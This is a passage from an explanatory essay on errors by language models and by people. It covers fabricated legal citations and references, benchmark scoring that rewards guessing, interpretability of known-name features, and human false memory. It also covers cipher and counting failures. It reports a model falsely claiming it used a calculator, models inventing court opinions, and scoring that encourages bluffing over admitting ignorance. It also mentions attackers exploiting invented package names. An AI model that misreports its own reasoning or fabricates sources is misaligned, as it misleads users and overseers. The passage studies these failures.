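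Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, so the success is evidence about a model working with people. It also doesn't show how the model found the map. Tao's explanation starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, which normally has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. But mathematicians worked out this geometry afterwards, and Fable may have found the map another way.

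The same reasoning applies to experiments in which no answer is right or wrong. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One puppet pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. When offered both puppets, nearly all the infants reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced after the helper got it to the top, but never after the other puppet pushed it down, so the infants might simply have liked the bouncing. Both explanations predicted a preference for the helper, so the original result didn't show which was right. When the second group moved the bounce to the episodes with the unhelpful puppet, the infants preferred that puppet.

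The dispute continued, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for either puppet. But the 2012 test was well designed, because it put the infants in a situation where the two explanations predicted different behavior. For the same reason, the claim that errors reveal more than successes needs correcting. An answer is diagnostic when rival explanations predict different answers. Errors often meet that condition because there are so many ways to be wrong, but a correct answer also meets it when only one of the explanations predicts it.

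## Invented facts and sources

Anyone with access to a library catalogue can check whether a cited work exists and whether its title, authors, journal and year are correct. People and language models both get references wrong, and the form of the error often shows how the writer came by the reference.

### How people get references wrong

Researchers who check references distinguish citation errors from quotation errors. A citation error is a mistake in the details of a reference, such as a misspelt name or a wrong page number. A quotation error is a claim that the cited source doesn't support, even if the reference is accurate.

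Citation errors are common, and most are small. Mohta (2008), in *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, checked 106 references from one issue of an Indian journal of paediatric surgery and found errors in 29 of them, about 27 percent. Most of the errors were in authors' names. There were 22 wrong names of co-authors and 7 of first authors, but only 2 wrong journals and 1 wrong year.

Quotation errors are harder to find, because someone has to read the source. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations in medical writing. They estimated that 16.9 percent were wrong, and that 8.0 percent seriously misrepresented the source. One article mentioned "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A more serious error was a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome,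 a brain disorder, whose cited sources didn't mention the syndrome. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so this is close to a purely human error rate, and it did not improve over that period. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* similarly estimates an error rate of 14.5 percent for original research articles.

Misprints can show where a reference came from. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined about 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper and found misprints in 196 of them. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. So many people were unlikely to make the same typing error independently, so most of them must have copied someone else's reference. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the odds of repeating a four-digit misprint by accident at one in 10,000, which is too low because only 36 numbers differ from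 a given four-digit number in exactly one digit. But even at one in 36, chance would account for about five copies of a misprint, not 78. They estimated that fewer than a quarter of the people who cited the paper had consulted it. A correct reference doesn't show whether the person who cited the paper read it or copied the reference.

### References to works that do not exist

In 2023 two lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, their submission cited at least six cases that didn't exist, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. When the court asked about these cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also generated these, and they contained more invented citations. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

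For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. A DeepSeek model gave another title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. Each answer reads like a real dissertation title and suits Kalai's field, but none is a garbled version of the real reference, as a misprint would be.

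Invented references therefore tend to be wrong in several places at once. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 hallucinated references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. All 100 had several wrong details, and 66 were completely fabricated. By Mohta's figures, a person would get the first author, the journal and the year all wrong in about one reference in 85,000 if those errors were independent. They aren't fully independent, since a careless author may get everything wrong and a confused one may cite a different paper. Still, a reference with every detail wrong is strong evidence against a simple copying error.

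Models also make errors that look more human. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found mistakes in 43 percent of GPT-3.5's references to real works and 24 percent of GPT-4's. Wrong volume, issue or page numbers were among the most frequent mistakes. Other references fall between complete invention and these mistakes because they combine real parts. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes one in a computing-education paper that gave a real title and the right conference but listed prominent scholars who hadn't written the work.

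Models also write code that relies on software packages (published bundles of code) that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for people to install it. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues studied 16 models and found that commercial models invented at least 5.2 percent of the packages they recommended, and open models at least 21.7 percent. They then took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. In 43 percent of cases the same invented name came back every time, and in 39 percent it never came back. Some of the errors are therefore systematic, while others are closer to guesses. The systematic ones are more useful to an attacker, who has to know the name in advance.

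### How many invented sources there are

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started his database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it omits inventions that nobody noticed. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By 23 November 2026 it had reached 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

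The number of new cases has fallen during 2026. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions, since the database now has 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than it contained at the end of 2025.

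Invented references in scientific papers were still becoming more common at the last measurement. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, published in The Lancet by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. One paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found the same trend at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

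The largest estimate comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers by looking up each title in scholarly databases. Searches for some real works also fail, so the researchers took the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four collections they studied.

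The two audits found very different rates of invented references. The Lancet team identified 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. For the same archive of biomedical papers, Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27 percent, or one in 370, for August 2025. The Lancet figure includes earlier years, when fewer references were invented, but the methods also differ. Practical Neurology reports that the Lancet audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, a number that PubMed assigns to each paper it lists, and did not estimate how many invented references it had missed. The Lancet figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

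Neither audit observed anyone using a model, and the Lancet paper lists fraudulent paper-writing businesses and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes of the invented references. However, Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44. They also found the invented references spread thinly over many papers that otherwise cite real works. This pattern fits authors who accept a model's suggestions without checking them all better than it fits wholesale fraud. Reviewers rarely catch invented references, and 85 percent of those in a sample of biology preprints remained in the published article.

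Even at the higher estimate, invented references are much rarer in medicine than the ordinary human error of citing a real source for something it doesn't say. Baethge and Jergas's rate of serious misquotation is about 30 times the rate of invented references that Zhao and colleagues found in biomedical papers. Models can also misquote real sources, and searching for a cited title won't reveal that error.

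### Why a model trained on true statements still writes false ones

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two stages, starting with pretraining. They show that a model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The argument applies to any system that learns to match the probabilities of a body of text, not only to those that predict one token at a time.

Kalai and colleagues start by comparing writing statements with judging them. In what they call the Is-It-Valid problem, the task is to decide whether each statement in a set is valid. Half the statements are true ones from the training text, and half are picked at random from all plausible falsehoods. Any language model can be used for this task, because it assigns every statement a probability. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods,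 and to reject it otherwise.

The judge can make two kinds of error, and both imply that the model writes falsehoods:

- When the judge accepts a falsehood, the model has given that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it.
- When the judge rejects a truth, the model has given that truth too little probability. The probabilities must add up to one, so the missing part has to go somewhere else, and in a well-calibrated model most of it goes to falsehoods.

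Adding the two gives

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model writes a falsehood, err_iiv is the judge's error rate and |V| is the number of valid statements. The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up only half of the pile. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements the judge accepts with how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

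The formula means that a well-calibrated model can't avoid writing false statements unless it can tell them from true ones. Sometimes a pattern makes that possible, as with spelling. But no pattern connects people with their birthdays, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help a model predict another person's.

### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

The error rate for facts that follow no pattern depends on how many of them are missing from the training text. Researchers can't count the missing facts directly, but they can estimate their number from how many facts appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

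Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are about people whose birthday appears only once. If you removed one statement at random, there would be a one in five chance that the remaining text didn't give that person's birthday. About one in five new birthday statements from the same sources should therefore concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. The model can only guess those birthdays, and a guess at one of 365 dates is wrong 364 times out of 365.

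Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this that holds with at least 99 percent probability. If s is the share of statements that appear once and N is the number of statements,

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s = 0.20 and N = 100 million, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore give a false birthday at least 18 percent of the time. With only a million statements, the third term is much larger, and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 percent.

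The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many other facts the text left out. This doesn't mean that models get the facts that appear once wrong, since a model might memorise all of them.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The variation suggests a guess rather than a false belief, so in this case repeating the question would have exposed the error.

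The minimum applies to a model that has only been pretrained and that reproduces the probabilities of its training text. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know". The minimum doesn't apply to such a program because it would be a very poor model of how people write.

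### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" where it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 questions out of 100 and has a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, on average it scores 64 and gives 36 false answers. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

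"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares the model to a student who bluffs in an exam. People also learn outside school, where inventing someone's birthday soon leads to embarrassment, but developers judge models mainly by exam-style tests.

The remedy they propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which doesn't follow from their formula and would put the threshold at two-thirds.) Someone who is right with probability p can expect

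p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is zero at p = 0.75. At 90 percent confidence an answer earns 0.6 points on average, and at 60 percent it loses 0.6. In the example above, guessing at the 40 unknown questions would now lower the score from 60 to −44.

Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI benchmarks to do the same, because developers may ignore a separate hallucination test if guessing raises their models' scores on all the others.

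This part of the account is less secure than the mathematics of pretraining. It shows that developers who train for high scores on such tests have an incentive to produce models that guess, but not how much guessing this incentive causes. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 do show that post-training can affect calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the model gave to its answers closely matched its success rate after pretraining, but less closely after post-training.

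### Familiar names inside the model

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) also looked inside Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, for the point at which a model answers or declines. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, or features, each active on only a few inputs. One feature responded to names the model could recall facts about, whether of basketball players, films, cities or songs, and another responded to names it couldn't. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

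The researchers then strengthened the feature for unknown names in the smaller model, which made the model decline almost every question, including one about a famous player. Strengthening the feature for known names had a weaker effect, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The researchers had found both features in the version of the model without post-training, and the features still controlled refusals in the chat version. So post-training seems to have used a distinction that the model had already learned.

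Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and it answers when features that signal a known name switch that default off. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declined a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but made up details about him when the researchers artificially activated the signal for a known name.

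The same thing can happen without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by three other people. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to stop the model from refusing, but the model couldn't produce the title of a paper he had written.

Together, this mechanism and the bound for facts seen only once predict where a model should make errors. It should do well on common facts about famous people and decline questions about names that were not in its training data. Errors should be most likely on rare facts about familiar names, such as the title of a researcher's dissertation, because the familiar name prompts the model to answer even though it lacks the fact.

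The references in published papers partly fit this prediction. When Zhao and colleagues could match a name in an invented reference to a real person, that person had on average 68.8 percent more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references. But a prominent name is also more probable in a list of authors, so the same result could arise without any misfiring refusal. Many other invented references name people who don't seem to exist. Experiments like Anthropic's, in which researchers change the signal and watch the answer change, are better evidence for the mechanism.

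### False memories and confabulation in people

People also produce detailed falsehoods that they believe. The standard laboratory method for studying this began with an experiment that James Deese published in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995). They read people lists of words that were all associated with a word not on the list. For example, "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream" are all associated with "sleep". In their first experiment, people wrote down the missing word 40 percent of the time when they recalled the list. In the second, they did so 55 percent of the time, and on a later recognition test they accepted the missing words about as often as the words they had really heard. Many said they specifically remembered hearing the missing words.

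In this experiment, as with an invented dissertation title, the false item fits its context and the person or model shows little doubt about it. The error also reveals more about memory than a correct answer does. Someone who correctly recalls "bed" may have stored the word's sound or its meaning, but "sleep" can only have come from the meaning of the list. Unlike a model's guesses at a birthday, people's errors here are highly predictable, because nearly everyone who makes a mistake recalls the same wrong word. Nothing comparable draws the model to one particular date.

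*Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989), by Larry Jacoby and colleagues, describes a closer parallel to the misfiring refusal. People read a list of names that belonged to nobody famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. A day later, they mistook those names for famous ones more often than they did obscure names that weren't on the list. The names felt familiar, and people had forgotten why. Soon after reading the list, they didn't make this error because they still remembered where they had seen the names. Both people and models, then, can recognize a name as familiar without being able to retrieve much about it.

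Confabulation in the clinical sense is more severe. Some people with brain damage, including some with Korsakoff's syndrome, describe events that never happened, without intending to deceive. The Swiss neurologist Armin Schnider describes a 58-year-old woman in hospital after a burst aneurysm who was convinced that she was at home and had to feed her baby, who was in fact over 30. Schnider showed such patients a series of pictures and asked them to point out any that appeared twice. He then showed the same pictures as a new series, with the same instructions. Confabulating patients often claimed that a picture had already appeared in the new series when they had seen it only in the first. He concluded that they fail to suppress memories irrelevant to the present.

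People also confabulate explanations. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. They showed a chicken's claw to one man's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to his right. With one hand he picked a picture of a chicken, and with the other a picture of a shovel. When they asked about the shovel, he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it produced a reason from the information it had.

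Schnider's patients mostly misplace real memories. The Karpathy answer is similar, since the paper exists and only the attribution is false. But ChatGPT assembled the Avianca cases from the typical parts of a court decision, with no real case behind them. Confabulation also follows damage to a system that normally works, while according to the birthday argument, a model will make errors even if its pretraining goes exactly as planned.

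### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Researchers disagree about what to call these errors, and each of the usual names suggests a different cause. A human hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, so the word suggests that a model perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it, but a chatbot that invents a dissertation title hasn't perceived anything. Kalai and colleagues keep the word because it is established, though they note that the error differs fundamentally from human hallucination.

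"Confabulation" avoids the reference to perception. It suggests that a gap in memory is filled without any intent to deceive, which suits the invented birthdays well. It also suggests that memory works properly the rest of the time. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses the word more narrowly, for a model's reports about its own internal states that aren't based on those states.

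Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, reject both terms in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They take their definition of bullshit from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who care enough to hide the truth. Soft bullshit is any speech produced without concern for truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its purpose is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it has intentions.

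They object to "hallucination" and "confabulation" mainly because these terms make false outputs sound like malfunctions. In their view, the same process produces true and false statements, and it never aims at truth. The account of pretraining by Kalai and colleagues partly supports this, since a model learns to match its training text and can produce false statements without malfunctioning. The comparison with a student bluffing in an exam also partly supports it.

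The experiments on known and unknown names count against the stronger claim that truth plays no part in what a model writes. If it played none, we would have no reason to expect an internal signal that tracks whether the model can recall facts about a name, let alone one that determines whether it answers. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that tracking familiarity isn't the same as caring about truth, and the Karpathy example shows that a model can recognize a name and still write something false about it.

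Some outputs fit Frankfurt's description better than others. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out directly. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation inside it. They called this bullshitting. This process differs from a misfiring refusal, so using a single word for all false outputs will hide differences that matter for fixing them.

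### How often models admit ignorance

The company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). It has 6,000 difficult questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Models work from memory, without web search. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, since not answering is better than being wrong. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

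The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one, so it is a poor guide to how often users will get false answers. If a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right and the other ten wrong, its hallucination rate is 100 percent. If another gets 20 right and 20 wrong and declines the other 60, its rate is 25 percent, although it gave twice as many false answers. The benchmark's main score therefore subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones.

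In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high setting, answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16 percent correctly, but its hallucination rate was only 26 percent.

Scores had risen a lot by late 2026, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent.

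These figures are enough to work out roughly how two of the models behaved, and how they would rank under other scoring rules.

| Per 100 questions (approximate) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 |
| Incorrect | 22 | 5 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 10 | 37 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 68 | 59 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 46 | 54 |
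| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 2 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 would rank first on a test that counts only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues describe how such scoring rewards guessing. Under their three-point penalty for wrong answers, which corresponds to a 75 percent confidence threshold, Gemini 4 Carbon would lead by a wide margin. The last row is somewhat unfair to both models, since neither was told of the penalty and either might have answered less often if it had been.

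The results also bear on Schneier and Sanders' claims that models' errors don't cluster by topic and that models don't admit ignorance when they make them. If each model's errors were spread evenly across subjects, the same model should lead in every subject, apart from chance. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and science. This is evidence against an even spread, though it doesn't show that models' errors are as concentrated as those of a person who never studied law.

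Models differ in how often they admit ignorance. When Gemini 4 Argon didn't have the correct answer, it gave a wrong one only 4 percent of the time. The figures imply a rate of about two-thirds for Fable 5.1, despite the instruction to answer only when confident. Most chatbot users don't include such an instruction, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

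## Ciphers, counting and reversed sentences

A model that invents someone's birthday lacks a fact, but models also make errors when the question contains everything they need, such as when they are asked to reverse the order of the words in a sentence. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted what would make such tasks hard, using only general knowledge of how developers train language models. Autoregression means predicting each piece of text from the pieces before it.

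They reasoned as biologists do when they predict an animal's abilities from how it lives. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again months later, while scrub jays depend much less on buried food. From this, a biologist could predict that nutcrackers would do better than scrub jays in tests of spatial memory, and they do.

### Three predictions

For a language model, the equivalent of the bird's way of life is its training to predict text, most of it from the internet. The architecture is a neural network, which learns statistical regularities and usually does better on things it has seen more often. McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from this:

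- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complex, because the training text contains more examples of the common ones.
- Models will do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They have learned to produce probable text, so they will lean towards it whenever they are unsure.
- Models will sometimes do better when the input is probable, but this effect will be weaker. It should matter only where a model relies on experience with that particular input. A model is more likely to have seen the coded form of "time" than that of "emit", for instance.

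McCoy and colleagues' predictions are surprising because they concern tasks with a single right answer that a fixed procedure can find. A program that reverses a list, for example, works equally well on any words. The predictions would not be surprising if the task were to continue a story.

### What GPT-4 got wrong in 2023

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One task used the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". People on internet forums commonly use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide hints and spoilers.

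To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers used three sets of sentences. The first was 100 sentences from a news site. For the second, they replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?". For the third, they shuffled the words of the second. The table compares GPT-4's accuracy on the most and least probable answers. For the acronyms, the answers were common and rare words instead of sentences.

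| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a sentence in rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The models also counted more accurately when the answer was a common number. GPT-4 correctly counted a list of 30 letters but reported a list of 29 as 30. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that over repeated trials GPT-4 was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent when it was 29. Longer lists are also harder to count, so McCoy and colleagues took numbers at least twice as common as their neighbours on either side and compared accuracy on the two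 groups, which have the same average size. The models still did much better on the common numbers.

The frequency of the task mattered even more. There are 25 possible shifts, and GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3, about half with a shift of 13, and less than 3 percent with any other shift. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for a first example, Julius Caesar used 3, and the forums use 13. A person who can shift letters by one place and by three can presumably also shift them by two, but GPT-4 got only 2 percent of those right. Its accuracy didn't follow frequency exactly, since 13 was by far the most common shift in the researchers' sample of web text and GPT-4 did worse on it than on 1 or 3.

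GPT-4 sorted 80 percent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order. People would probably find reverse order harder too, so the gap could be due to difficulty rather than rarity. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-4 sort numbers. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted 82 percent of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, so sorting backwards was not a problem in itself.

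The third prediction, about inputs, had weaker support, as expected. When GPT-4 had to put sentences into rot-13, it succeeded with 21 percent of the probable ones and 11 percent of the improbable ones. On most of the other tasks, the probability of the input made little or no difference. In rot-13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and shifting by 13 twice leads back to the start. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences and encoded only 21 percent. The difference has to come from the text. Encoding requires GPT-4 to produce gibberish from English, while decoding does the reverse, so an improbable output was evidently a bigger obstacle than an improbable input.

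### Why the wrong answers were fluent

In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a message in which each letter had been shifted 12 places in the alphabet. The right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Both sentences have nine words, and the first four words of each have the same lengths, but the rest have little in common. Someone who miscounted places in the alphabet would have produced misspelt words, but GPT-4 produced good English that was not in the message.

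McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The model has to find the output that is most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is how well a candidate answer fits the input. The second, the prior, is how probable that answer is as a piece of text, whatever the input. With a cipher, only one sentence fits, so every other candidate should have a likelihood of zero and the prior should make no difference. But a trained network only approximates the likelihood. It gives some probability to answers that don't fit, and a high prior can then lead it to choose one of them. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave much as if it calculated the two factors, not that it calculates them separately.

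Suppose a model has to count a list of 29 letters. Its imperfect count favours "29" over "30" by 0.6 to 0.4, but "30" is three times as common in text. The weights are then

"29": 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

"30": 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

so the probability of "30" is 1.2/1.8, or two-thirds. A model that samples from these probabilities will answer "30" two times in three. A model that always takes the most probable answer, as GPT-4 did in these experiments, will answer "30" every time. To get the answer right, it would need evidence that favoured "29" by more than three to one.

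The same preference helps when the list has 30 letters. If the count alone gives "30" a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4, the preference changes the weights to 1.8 and 0.4, which raises the probability of the right answer from 60 to 82 percent. GPT-4's nearly perfect score on lists of 30 letters is therefore poor evidence that it could count them. Its errors on lists of 29 reveal much more about how it arrived at "30".

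The account also predicts that the prior will matter more when a model has learned the task less well. With rot-13, GPT-4's answers were an average of 3.4 single-letter changes away from the correct ones. With a shift of 10, which is rare, the average was 68.4, and the answers were often famous sayings. One was the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

In a more demanding test, the researchers predicted which wrong answers the models would give. They changed one word in each sentence to a similar but implausible one, so that a question about people building a bridge "of their own" ended in "of their owl", and then encoded the sentences in rot-13. When decoding them, both models wrote the plausible word more often than the correct one. GPT-4, for example, turned "owl" back into "own". A model that was merely bad at ciphers could have made many other errors, so this result is stronger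 evidence for the account than a low score would be.

A few errors don't fit so well with a general preference for common text. GPT-4 decoded a sentence beginning "This decision was influenced" as one beginning "This decryption was engineered", although "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". The instructions had mentioned ciphers and decoding, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that these words made related ones more likely in the answer.

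### Letters hidden inside tokens

Tokens provide a separate explanation for errors with letters, since a model has to learn which letters each token contains. GPT-4 had learned this well, correctly spelling 99.9 percent of 1,000 words it received as single tokens. But a model that can spell a word when asked may not have the letters readily available when it has to count or shift them.

If models make these errors because they lean towards familiar text, they should handle English words better than random strings of letters. If they make them because tokens hide the letters, random strings should be easier, since they break up into shorter tokens. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Most tasks used words and random strings of matching lengths. The English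 words averaged 3.2 letters per token and the random strings 1.9. Only 25 of 197 comparisons showed a clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of them, which favours the token explanation.

When the models counted the letters in English words without reasoning first, they were right for 97.7 percent of single-token words and 46.2 percent of words with six or more tokens. With reasoning, accuracy still fell from 100 to 75 percent. Length may explain part of this decline, since words with more tokens tend to have more letters. Wrong answers were often off by one. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, gave 11 as the length of "undeclared", which has ten letters and reaches the model as the tokens "unde", "cl" and "ared".

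*CharBench* found that tokens mattered less when models counted how often a letter occurs in a word. GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (0.009), but it tended to fall as the true count rose (a correlation of −0.34). Models also tended to undercount. When the task was to give a letter's position, GPT-4o's accuracy depended most on the length of the token containing the letter, and longer tokens led to more errors. GPT-4o was right about 89 percent of the time when counting a letter and about 64 percent when locating one. Tokenization therefore seems to interfere more with locating letters than with counting them.

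### How people might do

McCoy and colleagues did not test people on these tasks, so their results don't show how much people and models differ. They expected people to show most of the same effects, but more weakly.

People share the preference for probable wording. They read common and predictable words faster than rare or unexpected ones, and their slips of the tongue tend to form real words, as in "darn bore" for "barn door". People also correct what they read. In a 2013 study by Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues cite this study and think people would therefore probably also write "own" for "owl".

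But a person could also arrive at "own", in a different way. They could write out the alphabet twice, with one copy shifted against the other, and look up each letter. They might correctly get "owl", assume they had made a mistake, and change it. This error would therefore be a poor way to tell a person from a model.

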